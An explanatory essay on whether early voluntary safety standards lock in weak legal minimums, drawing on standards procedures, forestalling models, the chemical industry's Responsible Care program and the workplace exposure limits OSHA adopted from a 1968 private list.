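# Do voluntary standards written before regulation lock in weak safety norms?

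## What voluntary standards are and how they become law

A voluntary standard is a written specification, agreed in a standards body or an industry group, that no law requires anyone to follow. Voluntary standards cover the strength of ladders, the fencing around factory robots and, more recently, the management of artificial intelligence. Standards bodies draft and publish them by a set procedure. These bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, ASTM International in the United States and, in Europe, ETSI and the paired bodies CEN and CENELEC. Companies often write safety standards before any government regulates the hazard, because they encounter a new technology first and have most of the knowledge about it. Legislators who act later find a standard already in use. It may help them set a higher legal minimum than they could have alone, or it may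 keep that minimum low.

### Standards, commitments, codes and regulations

A standard differs from a law in that compliance is voluntary. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the treaty that limits how far product rules may hinder imports, defines a standard as a document that a recognized body has approved for common and repeated use, "with which compliance is not mandatory". A technical regulation covers the same matters (product characteristics, production methods, labels), but sellers must obey it.

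A voluntary commitment is a public promise by named companies. It is less detailed than a standard, usually worded in general terms and with no test for whether the companies have kept it. Codes vary more. They may come from a trade association, a ministry or a standards body, and their contents can range from testable provisions to loose advice. The trade-law scholar Peng, in *Autonomous Vehicle Standards under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement*, found governments issuing non-binding texts on driverless cars as "guidance", "recommendations", "best practices" and "codes of conduct". The label can still have legal consequences. The White House budget office, OMB (2016), excludes "institutional codes of ethics" from the definition of a standard in Circular A-119, its instructions to US agencies on using standards, so the federal duty to use existing standards does not apply to such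 codes.

Standards also differ in what they specify. A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as a maximum surface temperature for a heater, and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. A design standard prescribes how the product must be built, such as the type of grille or the thickness of the steel. A management-system standard requires an organization to have certain procedures, such as a yearly risk review, but doesn't set the result, so a company could comply fully and still sell a dangerous product.

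None of these texts, taken alone, changes the safety floor, the lowest level of safety that a seller or operator can offer without breaking a binding rule. A voluntary standard may change what most companies do, but a company that ignores it is still within the law.

### Who drafts, who votes, and what consensus means

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and those that take an active part in a committee are its participating members. According to ISO, the process starts with a three-month vote on whether to develop the standard. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree, and at least five must nominate experts. A working group of experts then writes drafts until its members agree on one, and the parent committee comments on that draft and revises it. Every national member may then vote on the text over three months, and a final two-month yes-or-no vote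 follows.

A draft must meet two thresholds in each of the last two votes. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating members must vote in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If a committee has thirty participating members, all of whom vote, and sixty votes are cast worldwide, the draft needs at least twenty votes from those members and fails if sixteen or more of the sixty votes are negative.

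Governments do not necessarily write voluntary standards. Under the procedural rules shared by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2026), national bodies appoint working-group experts, who then act "in a personal capacity", though they still have employers. Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019), in *Robots, standards and the law*, argue that in new technologies, normally only producers have the know-how to write a standard and the money to keep attending meetings. Consumer groups, human rights organizations and the governments of poorer countries have much less of both.

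OMB defines consensus as general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", reached through a fair process for considering objections. It also expects a standards body to be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, and offer due process and an appeal. These procedural safeguards make it more likely that someone will raise a hazard, but the resulting standard reflects the level of safety that enough participants could accept, which might not be the level the hazard requires.

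### Four routes to legal force

Voluntary standards become law most directly through incorporation by reference. An agency proposes a regulation that cites a standard by number and edition, takes public comment and issues the final rule. From the effective date, breaching the standard is illegal. In US federal practice, the citation covers only the named edition, so if the standards body tightens its text five years later, the legal requirement stays the same until the agency goes through rulemaking again. OMB instructs agencies to review old rules partly to keep cited standards from falling too far behind. Standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and many sell them, so agencies must explain how affected people can obtain a standard that has become law.

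An agency can also keep the standard outside the regulation. It writes the outcome it wants into law, then announces that it accepts a particular standard as a means of compliance, or one way to meet the requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration has certified small airplanes this way since 2017, with ASTM standards supplying much of the detail. A manufacturer may propose another method but has to persuade the agency that it works. This approach is easier to keep current than incorporation by reference, because the agency can accept a newer edition without rewriting the rule. It also gives considerable power to whoever writes the accepted method, because following it will usually be the cheapest way to get approval.

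In European product law, legislators set essential safety requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks a European standards body to write the technical detail. Once the Commission cites the result in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonized standard. A product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as lawful unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers can also prove compliance by other technical means. Fosch Villaronga and Golia give the Machinery Directive of 2006 as an example. ISO's standard for industrial robots entered European law through that directive, and it kept workers safe mainly by fencing the robots off from them. In 2019 there was still no harmonized standard for collaborative robots, which work beside people with no fence, so their makers had to meet the general legal duty without an agreed way to do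 it. The EU's AI Act also relies on harmonized standards.

The remaining route is through the courts and requires no action by a regulator. Even when a statute doesn't mention standards, judges can bring them in through open-ended concepts such as "best practices" or good faith. A US negligence suit turns on whether the defendant took reasonable care. A manufacturer can cite its compliance with an industry standard as evidence of such care, and an injured plaintiff can cite non-compliance as evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radio receivers, although few tug operators supplied them at the time. Compliance protects a company better against punitive damages, which require something closer to recklessness. Pennsylvania is an outlier in that its supreme court keeps industry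 standards out of strict-liability suits, reasoning that such suits concern the product rather than its maker's conduct.

### Three rules that favor existing standards

Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which OMB quotes, requires federal agencies to use technical standards that voluntary consensus bodies have written or adopted, unless doing so would be inconsistent with law "or otherwise impractical". OMB reads "impractical" to include a standard that is inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another. It also tells agencies to consider, among other things, the level of protection a standard provides and any change in knowledge or technology since its last revision. An agency with evidence that a standard is too weak can therefore refuse it, but if it prefers to write its own, it must send OMB a report with its reasons.

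Consumer products come under a stricter rule. Congress can ban a product by name, as it did in 2022 with the U.S. Code's *Banning of inclined sleepers for infants*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, has much less freedom. When it opens a rulemaking with an advance notice under section 9 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must invite anyone to submit a plan for developing or modifying a voluntary standard. If it then finds that the resulting standard would adequately reduce the risk and that substantial compliance is likely, it must end the rulemaking and rely on the standard. The U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards*, section 7 of the same Act, states this duty in general form.

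Where companies have already adopted and implemented a standard, the Commission can issue a rule only after finding that compliance with the standard would probably not reduce the risk adequately, or that too few companies would comply. It must also find that its rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. Since 1990, the Commission has been able to defer only to a standard that already exists, so a promise to write one is not enough. But under the U.S. Code, a standard exists once its developer has given it final approval, regardless of its effective date. An industry facing a rulemaking therefore has a strong reason to finish a standard quickly. Once the Commission has relied on a standard, companies must report any product that fails it, under a separate provision of the U.S. Code.

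The third rule is an obligation between governments. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement, a country that needs a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards where they exist "or their completion is imminent". A country may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or technological problems. Safety is a legitimate objective, and the preamble recognizes each country's right to protect life and health at the level it considers appropriate. Still, countries have an incentive to follow the standard. A safety regulation that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country whose rule departs from the standard and may significantly affect trade must notify the other members and take their comments into account.

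The agreement covers products but not services. Peng thinks driverless cars are hard to classify under it, since a shared, fully automated car looks more like a transport service than a product.

Of the three, section 9 has the most power to prevent a binding rule, while the other two mostly shape what a rule contains. Under all three, a government may go beyond the existing standard, but it must justify the difference.

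### Two claims about early standards

The favorable view is that writing standards early raises the minimum level of safety. Regulators facing a new technology seldom have the expertise to draft good requirements, and a standard gives them definitions and test methods that engineers have already tried. Cihon (2019) made this case for AI in *Standards for AI Governance*, noting that international standards had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and that treaties, national mandates and government purchasing can later enforce standards that began as voluntary. He wanted AI researchers to join the standards committees early. Peng adds that voluntary standards are cheaper to administer and easier to adapt. On this view, without an early standard there would often be no rule of any kind for years.

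The opposing claim is that early standards set a minimum that suits incumbents, who write down roughly what they already do, and that legislators then naturally start from that text. Fosch Villaronga and Golia describe why the minimum might persist: states find it far cheaper to adopt rules that operators already use than to write new ones, and abandoning an established standard can be prohibitively expensive. The result would be lock-in, in which a weak requirement stays in law or practice because it was written first, even after evidence and technology would support a stronger one.

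Neither claim holds everywhere. Cihon himself noted that the leading AI laboratories were "conspicuously absent" from standards work in 2019, and that the work under way might miss important safety aims. Legislators also sometimes override industry standards. Industry had separate standards for personal-care robots and medical devices, but Fosch Villaronga and Golia report that exoskeletons now have to comply with the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, whether they are for rehabilitation, daily living or industrial work.

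Both claims can also be true of the same standard, which might raise safety at first but hold it down twenty years later. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the standard and how easy it is to revise.

### What to establish in each case

To judge between them, we need to know what companies did before the standard, what the standard required, what the law later required and when, and what happened to practice and harm. To see why each of these matters, suppose an industry standard caps the surface temperature of portable heaters at 90 degrees Celsius, and ten years later a regulator writes the same limit into law.

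If nearly every heater already ran below 90, the standard only recorded existing practice, but if most ran at 110, makers had to change their heaters to meet it. The wording also matters, because a cap with a test method is stricter than advice to "consider" surface temperature. The date of the law shows how long a careless maker could keep selling hotter heaters. A fall in burn injuries would show that the standard or the law helped, provided that nothing else, such as a shift to central heating, explains it.

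The law and the standard both set the limit at 90, but this match shows lock-in only if the evidence supported 80, manufacturers could have reached 80 at reasonable cost, and the law stayed at 90 because the standard was already there. The regulator may instead have tested a limit of 80, found that heaters meeting it could not warm a room, and concluded that the industry had chosen well. Or there may have been too little political support to pass any rule without the standard, in which case the standard raised the minimum level of safety. The agency's published reasons can help to establish which of these happened, as can the experience of countries that regulated without the standard.

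Even if the law ends up at 70 degrees, the earlier standard still did harm if it reduced the pressure on legislators for eight of those ten years, because people suffered burns during the delay. Adopting a voluntary measure to weaken demand for a stricter law is called forestalling.

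## Why companies write rules early, and what experiments show

Companies can prevent a law without making anyone worse off. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so its supporters might reasonably decide not to campaign if the industry gives them most of what they want without one. Whether the public gains or loses depends on how much the industry delivers and whether people can tell how much it has delivered.

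### A model of forestalling

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) turned this idea into an economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, for example by cutting pollution. Citizens see the result and decide whether organizing for a law is worth the effort. If they organize, a political contest settles what the law requires; otherwise, the voluntary level stands.

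In this model, companies keep citizens out of politics by making them better off, whereas in the usual economic models of entry, an established firm keeps out a competitor by making the market less attractive to it. Each voluntary improvement stays in place even if citizens later campaign for a law, so it reduces what the law could add.

Suppose a strict law is worth 60 units to citizens, and winning it costs them 15. With no voluntary measure, they campaign and gain 45. If the industry first adopts a measure worth 48, a law would add only 12, which is less than the campaign costs, so citizens don't campaign. They end up with 48 instead of 45. The companies also gain if the measure costs them less than the law and the political fight would have.

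More generally, if the law is worth L to citizens, the voluntary measure is worth V and a campaign costs c, citizens organize only when L − V is greater than c. The cheapest measure that prevents a campaign is therefore worth L − c, or 45 in this example, the same as citizens would have netted from campaigning. Because they can always organize, they hold back only when doing so leaves them at least as well off.

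But "no worse off" is relative to what citizens could have gained by campaigning, which may not be much. If a campaign costs 40 instead of 15, a voluntary measure worth 20 is enough to prevent it. Citizens end up with 20 either way, although the strict law would have given them protection worth 60. We should expect weak voluntary measures where the people at risk are scattered or don't know they are at risk, because organizing costs them so much.

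The argument also requires citizens to know what the measure is worth. Suppose that nobody enforces it and it is worth 20, but everyone believes it is worth 48. As before, citizens don't campaign, so they end up with 20 instead of the 45 that a campaign would have netted, a loss of 25. If they had known the truth, they would have seen that a law could add 40 at a cost of 15.

This reasoning alone does not make a weak requirement last. If new evidence raises the value of the strict law from 60 to 80, the law would add 32 to a measure worth 48, and a campaign costing 15 is worthwhile again. Lock-in requires that the existing measure also make the law harder to win. The hurdles in section 9 of the Consumer Product Safety Act could have this effect. If such a hurdle raised the cost of a campaign from 15 to 35, citizens would not campaign even with the new evidence.

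Maxwell and colleagues tested one prediction of their model using data on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more when the threat grew. This fits the model, but these members may also put pressure on companies directly, as neighbors or customers. The result also doesn't show whether the cuts prevented any laws.

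### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

To test whether voluntary measures weaken demand for laws, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (*American Political Science Review*, 2019) ran experiments on ordinary citizens, environmental activists and political officials. They first asked participants how strongly they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Then they described something companies might do voluntarily and asked about the strict regulation again.

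The descriptions varied in how much companies committed to do (depth) and how many companies took part (breadth). A deep measure might commit companies to containers with 70% recycled content, and a shallow one to 30%. Either every company in the industry took part or only half did.

The share of companies that joined a voluntary measure mattered more than how much they promised. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation outnumbered opponents 68% of the time when companies did nothing. If the whole industry joined, a deep measure cut this to 4% and a shallow one cut it to 16%. The shallow measure therefore gave companies about four-fifths of the political benefit while promising less than half as much recycled plastic. Deep measures that only half the industry joined lowered the figure slightly.

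If all companies are the same size, and those outside the scheme use no recycled plastic, then half an industry at 70% averages 35% recycled content, while a whole industry at 30% averages 30%. The narrow measure is about as good for the environment as the broad one, or slightly better, yet the broad one does far more to reduce demand for a ban. Malhotra suggests that people may regard a measure as a true substitute for regulation only when the whole industry takes part, and concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work. An industry that wanted to forestall a law cheaply would look for a requirement that its least willing member could accept.

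Malhotra, Monin and Tomz measured a different effect from the one in the model. Their participants didn't have to pay for a campaign, but they still supported the strict law less. This suggests that voluntary measures change what people want, as well as whether they find it worth fighting for. Forestalling a law also looks easier than the model implies, because participants who read about the 30% measure knew its size, so companies needn't deceive anyone.

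Still, survey answers differ from political behavior. Participants answered the same question before and after reading a short description, which may have encouraged them to show that they had taken it into account. In a real dispute, they would also hear campaigners call the measure inadequate, and officials would have to consider their party, budget and constituents. The 68% and 16% figures come from a simulation based on stated support, so they can't be read as the chances that a real law would pass. The experiments were about environmental policy, and people may be less forgiving when a product could injure them. I expect the ranking of broad over narrow measures to hold up better than the size of the difference.

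### Responsible Care

Participants in these experiments had no reason to doubt that companies would act as described. In the chemical industry, researchers could check whether companies kept their commitments, because the main trade association required every member to follow a common set of codes and government data showed how much each plant polluted.

The chemical industry created the program, Responsible Care, in response to a collapse in its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People living more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one company from another, so a company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.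 In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, from plant safety to customers' handling of products. They required companies to have certain procedures but let them decide what results to aim for. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

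King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which manufacturers must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of a fairly benign solvent. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level. This let them compare members with non-members without scoring companies worse for being large or for making products that are inherently dirty to produce.

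Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than their peers. In the main analysis, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, showed no significant effect. But that comparison depends entirely on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Membership in the sample went from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about the claim that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress, but were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

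The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade, and Lenox later attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, and so looked dirtier than they were and had less room to improve.

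King and Lenox attribute the result to the program's lack of inspections and penalties. A dirty company could join to protect its reputation and then put little effort into following the codes, since outsiders could not easily tell it apart from a clean one. King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets safety practices for American nuclear plants. The institute twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator. The regulator then inspected for itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. On this account, industry rules work when someone outside the industry can find out who is breaking them and act on it.

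In later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which adjust for which companies chose to join, members' plants had toxicity-weighted emissions about 16% higher than comparable plants, a worse result than in earlier evidence. But membership appears to have made accidents less likely over the same years. Estimates of the reduction range from under one to about three accidents per 100 plants each year, depending heavily on the statistical method. The same program could have had both effects. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, so managers have good reason to adopt a safer practice once they hear of it at an association meeting, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

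Outside inspection has also been disappointing. The association replaced its codes with a new management system, and from 2005 it required companies to have an independent auditor certify that they followed it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, 821 in total, between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

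These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they count against the view that Responsible Care only needed an auditor. An auditor who certifies a management system can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste, but can't check emissions against a limit if the program doesn't set one. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says he thinks effective programs need impartial checks, pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and a forum in which members can revise the rules.

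### Private and public standards for the same hazards

Responsible Care was run by a trade association, the kind of organization one would most expect to write weak rules. Many of the private standards that Americans rely on come from other kinds of organization. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared four private standards, including one from a trade association's laboratory, with government rules on the same hazards.

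He looked at explosions in grain elevators (large silos where grain dust can ignite), fires on aircraft, woodstoves and unvented gas space heaters. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), whose committees include firefighters, insurers and manufacturers, wrote the private standards for grain elevators and aircraft. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing organization, wrote the one for woodstoves. A committee linked to the American Gas Association's testing laboratories wrote the one for heaters. The government agencies were the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

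Cheit didn't have the data for a full cost-benefit comparison, and the private bodies had hardly ever attempted one. So he used a generous test, calling a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and broadly in line with its costs.

| Hazard | Private standard | Government rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
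| Fires on aircraft | NFPA: too strict | FAA: too strict |
| Woodstoves | UL: reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: too strict |
| Gas space heaters | Gas industry committee: reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: reasonable |

Only one of the four private standards was too weak. The aircraft standard required more fire extinguishers than the FAA's rule did, and a more expensive kind, for what Cheit considered a minuscule gain in safety. Four cases are too few to estimate how often private standards are strict, but they show that some are, and Cheit's account of the committees helps explain when this happens.

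It helps if some participants want more safety. Consumer groups were weak in all four private cases, but other participants sometimes argued for stricter rules. Insurers wanted fewer claims, makers of safety equipment wanted customers, and gas utilities had to send their own employees to deal with accidents. Airlines sent safety engineers, who cared less about cost than their colleagues in other departments did. The committee that wrote the aircraft standard never explicitly discussed costs. Producers generally let engineers decide on requirements that looked cheap and objected to those that didn't.

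Standards were also stronger where buyers insisted on them. Major retailers wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, gas utilities generally refused to install uncertified appliances, and many cities put UL's standards into their building codes. A manufacturer that disliked a UL requirement usually had little choice but to meet it. UL's staff wrote its standards and could use them without industry consensus, though they needed the support of most manufacturers. UL also earned its income from certifying products and faced lawsuits if certified products fell short, so it inspected each producer at least four times a year. This regime was much stricter than Responsible Care, and it arose without a regulator because a company that lost UL's mark would have lost sales.

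The grain elevator standard had no comparable backing. The NFPA employee responsible for it could not name any company or organization that used it. Elevator operators opposed any requirement to clean up dust, and engineers on the committee tended to see cleaning as a matter for management. The resulting standard barely dealt with grain dust, the main cause of the explosions.

Private bodies were often better informed, too. They knew what a requirement would cost, whereas the agencies probably underestimated costs in all four cases. Testing laboratories saw products before they went on sale and revised their standards as problems emerged. Government agencies tended to act late, often after a disaster, and to write one rule and leave it unchanged. The rule that goes out of date may well be the government's, so lock-in is not a problem only with industry standards.

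But the laboratories' knowledge had gaps. UL tested woodstoves under such controlled conditions that the tests never produced creosote, the flammable tar that builds up in chimneys and catches fire in people's homes. More generally, engineers disliked designing for misuse or poor maintenance, and wanted new technology to be proven before they required it.

Space heaters best illustrate how a threat of government regulation can strengthen a voluntary standard without securing every safeguard the government wants. While the Consumer Product Safety Commission was considering a rule, the gas industry's committee tightened its standard enough to drive a small bathroom heater off the market. But it refused to require an oxygen depletion sensor, an inexpensive safety device the Commission plainly wanted. Committee members cited antitrust law, because only one company supplied the sensor, but most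 were really worried about putting American manufacturers at a disadvantage. The committee added the sensor after the Commission made it compulsory. With woodstoves, the share of certified products rose sharply once the Commission proposed a labeling rule, and UL changed its own labels. But the grain elevator committee knew that OSHA was preparing a rule and did very little to prevent it.

Cheit concluded that forestalling was a dominant motive only in the heater case. He also thought the idea explained too much, since a lenient standard and a strict one can both look like attempts to keep the government away. Companies seldom know how much they must do to avoid a law, and cautious ones may do more than necessary. In the model's terms, if companies know that the law is worth 60 but believe a campaign might cost from 10 to 20, they need a measure worth 50 to be safe, even though 45 would be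 enough if the true cost is 15. Forestalling can hardly explain most private standards, since UL had more than 500 in force, while the Commission had written about a dozen since 1973.

The private standard came first in all four of Cheit's cases, and it never stopped the government from adding its own requirements. These cases are weaker evidence against lock-in than they appear, because Cheit chose hazards that had both a private standard and a government rule. His sample therefore excluded any industry that had prevented regulation completely. The agencies he looked at had also studied the hazards and reached their own views, whereas OSHA in its early years adopted private standards wholesale.

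## Workplace chemical limits: private figures from 1968 that stayed in US law

The standards for drones, driverless cars and AI are too recent to show whether voluntary standards lock in weak norms for decades. There is a much longer record for the private standards that OSHA adopted wholesale in 1971. Most of the limits OSHA set that year on toxic chemicals in workplace air came from a list that a private association of hygienists had published in 1968, and most of those limits are still in force.

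### How a private list became binding

The association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), had no formal ties to the government despite its name, though many of its members worked for public agencies. Every year, a committee of volunteers published a list of threshold limit values, the concentrations at which they believed nearly all workers could breathe a substance day after day without harm. The Labor Department had already applied the 1968 list to companies with government contracts, but no federal rule covered the rest of industry.

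For two years, section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allowed the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to make any "national consensus standard" or "established Federal standard" binding without a hearing or public comment. OSHA didn't have to prove that a limit was right, and it could leave out a standard only if adopting it would not improve safety. If two standards conflicted, OSHA had to choose the more protective one. For benzene, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) recommended 25 parts per million (ppm) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) recommended 10 ppm, so OSHA adopted 10 ppm.

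ACGIH's figures counted as federal standards because of the rule for contractors. OSHA adopted about 400 of them, plus about 25 from ANSI's predecessor, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). In August 1971 the Labor Department reissued the rule, printing the numbers in tables and not mentioning any ACGIH publication, according to OSHRC's *Senco Products, Inc*. Later ACGIH lists had no effect on the law, just as later editions have none when a rule incorporates a dated edition by reference.

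Congress meant these limits as a starting point, and a Senate report called it essential to improve and replace them as knowledge grew. ACGIH says its values are not meant to be legal standards. They are based only on health, and ACGIH opposes adopting them without also considering cost and feasibility.

### Corporate influence on the figures

Companies held most of the data on what their chemicals did to workers and had no duty to share it. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired ACGIH's committee, complained in 1969 that the American chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances was "pathetic". Still, ACGIH often relied on what companies did supply. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed ACGIH's published reasons for its limits and judged that unpublished company communications had been important for 104 of just under 600 substances. For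 15 of these, ACGIH cited nothing else. Castleman and Ziem tried to obtain the original communications but mostly failed.

That count can't be applied directly to US law, because it describes ACGIH's 1986 documentation, and many of the communications date from the 1970s, when employees of Dow and DuPont were primarily responsible for limits on their own companies' products. But some of Castleman and Ziem's case histories start earlier, including that of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, which had a limit of 500 ppm. In 1961 Theodore Torkelson, a toxicologist at Dow, published animal tests that found effects at 100 ppm. He recommended a limit of 50, and ACGIH's committee proposed to adopt it. In early 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low, and Torkelson himself suggested waiting for more experience. The committee put off the change,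 so OSHA adopted 500 in 1971. Three years later it emerged that workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that the gas caused similar tumors in animals at 50 ppm.

ACGIH raised its arsenic limit fivefold in 1948, without explanation, the same year a study of factory workers linked arsenic to cancer. OSHA adopted the higher figure. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, also quote a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of giving ACGIH data, particularly where the company felt a limit was too low.

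Stokinger defended the limits in 1988, writing that there had been no serious health effects in more than 40 years where exposures stayed at or below them. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked the limits against the human studies that ACGIH itself had cited for its 1976 list. They found usable data on 70 substances and 158 groups of people. Of those exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered some ill effect. This percentage is rough because half the groups had no more than about ten people, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect nearly everyone.

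Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits correlated with the exposures reported in these studies, while the share of people harmed had almost no relation to how far exposure was above or below the limit. They concluded that ACGIH tended to choose levels that industry seemed able to achieve. The committee could have done this without secret pressure, since it had acknowledged in the 1940s that it balanced health against cost. The findings suggest that many of the figures OSHA adopted reflected what better-run plants were already doing.

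### The failed update of 1989

By 1988 OSHA had issued full standards for only 24 substances. It said that reviewing the chemicals in use one at a time would take decades, so it proposed to regulate more than 400 at once, using ACGIH's latest list to choose them. The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212 and set limits for 164 that had none. About 90% of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

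Industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sued because it thought the rule was too weak. They disputed only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all of them.

The court relied on a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, which requires OSHA to show that workers face a significant risk at existing exposures before it can lower a limit. OSHA must also show that the new limit would reduce the risk and that the affected industries have the technology and money to comply. According to Justia's text of *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, the judges allowed OSHA to put 428 substances in one rule but required this proof for each one. For most substances, OSHA had summarized a few studies and then announced a limit.

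OSHA's treatment of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, was especially weak. The agency had compared dry cleaners' costs with the profits of the whole personal services sector, which includes barbers and funeral homes. The unions thought a limit as low as 10 ppm might be feasible, while the industry said even 25 ppm was not, and the judges couldn't tell from OSHA's explanation who was right.

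The court accepted that OSHA's shortcut might have been the only practical way to update the limits, but said Congress would have to authorize it. Congress has not done so. In Multinational Monitor (1992), an AFL-CIO official called the reasoning "not incorrect" but the outcome "extreme and unfortunate", because the court had also thrown out limits that nobody had challenged. The 1971 figures returned in 1993, when OSHA (1993) put the ruling into effect.

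OSHA tried again in 1995 on a smaller scale. It picked 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then to 7, and studied those for several years, but issued no new limits as a result.

### Carbon disulfide

Carbon disulfide, a solvent used to make rayon and cellophane, can damage the nerves and heart. Its legal limit for average exposure over an eight-hour shift came from ANSI's predecessor, but ACGIH recommended the same figure at the time.

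| Year | OSHA's binding limit | ACGIH's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 20 ppm | 20 ppm |
| 1986 | 20 ppm | 10 ppm |
| 1989 | 4 ppm | 10 ppm |
| 1993 | 20 ppm | 10 ppm |
| 2026 | 20 ppm | 1 ppm |

ACGIH admitted in 1976 that 20 ppm appeared to leave little margin of safety, and the studies that Roach and Rappaport collected suggest it left none. All 16 workers in a group exposed to 20 ppm suffered ill effects, as did 53 of 100 workers exposed to about 15 ppm and 39 of 100 exposed to less than about 10 ppm. These are old studies of a few workplaces, and they can't show that 1 ppm is the right limit, but they are strong evidence that 20 ppm is too high.

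Carbon disulfide was one of the seven substances that OSHA studied in the 1990s. The agency took no action, partly because exposures to some of them, including carbon disulfide, had fallen substantially since 1989. Many workers therefore had more protection than the law required. But the legal limit did not change, and an employer whose staff breathe 15 ppm all day still complies with it.

### A weak text or a law that is hard to amend

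Many of the 1968 figures were weak, but that doesn't explain why they lasted, since ACGIH itself kept updating its own limits. While OSHA set 12 new limits over about 20 years, ACGIH lowered 234 and added 168, according to Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, an environmental newsletter.

OSHA could also set stricter limits than ACGIH when it completed a full rulemaking. In 1974 it cut the vinyl chloride limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm, and the industry complied and soon resumed its growth. ACGIH did not adopt a new figure until 1977, when it chose 5 ppm. The obstacle was the amount of work each change required, which increased after the Supreme Court's decision. OSHA first proposed a 1 ppm limit for benzene in 1977 but did not issue a lasting one until 1987.

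The law thus made limits easier to adopt than to revise. OSHA needed no proof to set the carbon disulfide limit at 20 ppm, but it needs a great deal of proof to lower it. A weak limit can make that proof harder to assemble, because it ends the worst exposures, where harm is easiest to see, and OSHA must then show a significant risk at the lower exposures that remain.

Few groups openly supported keeping the old limits. In 2011 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, backed updating them, and in 2012 members of the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA) named this their top policy priority. Groups agreed less about how to update them. When OSHA consulted industry and labor in 1996, almost everyone wanted new limits, but no group fully supported the agency's plan.

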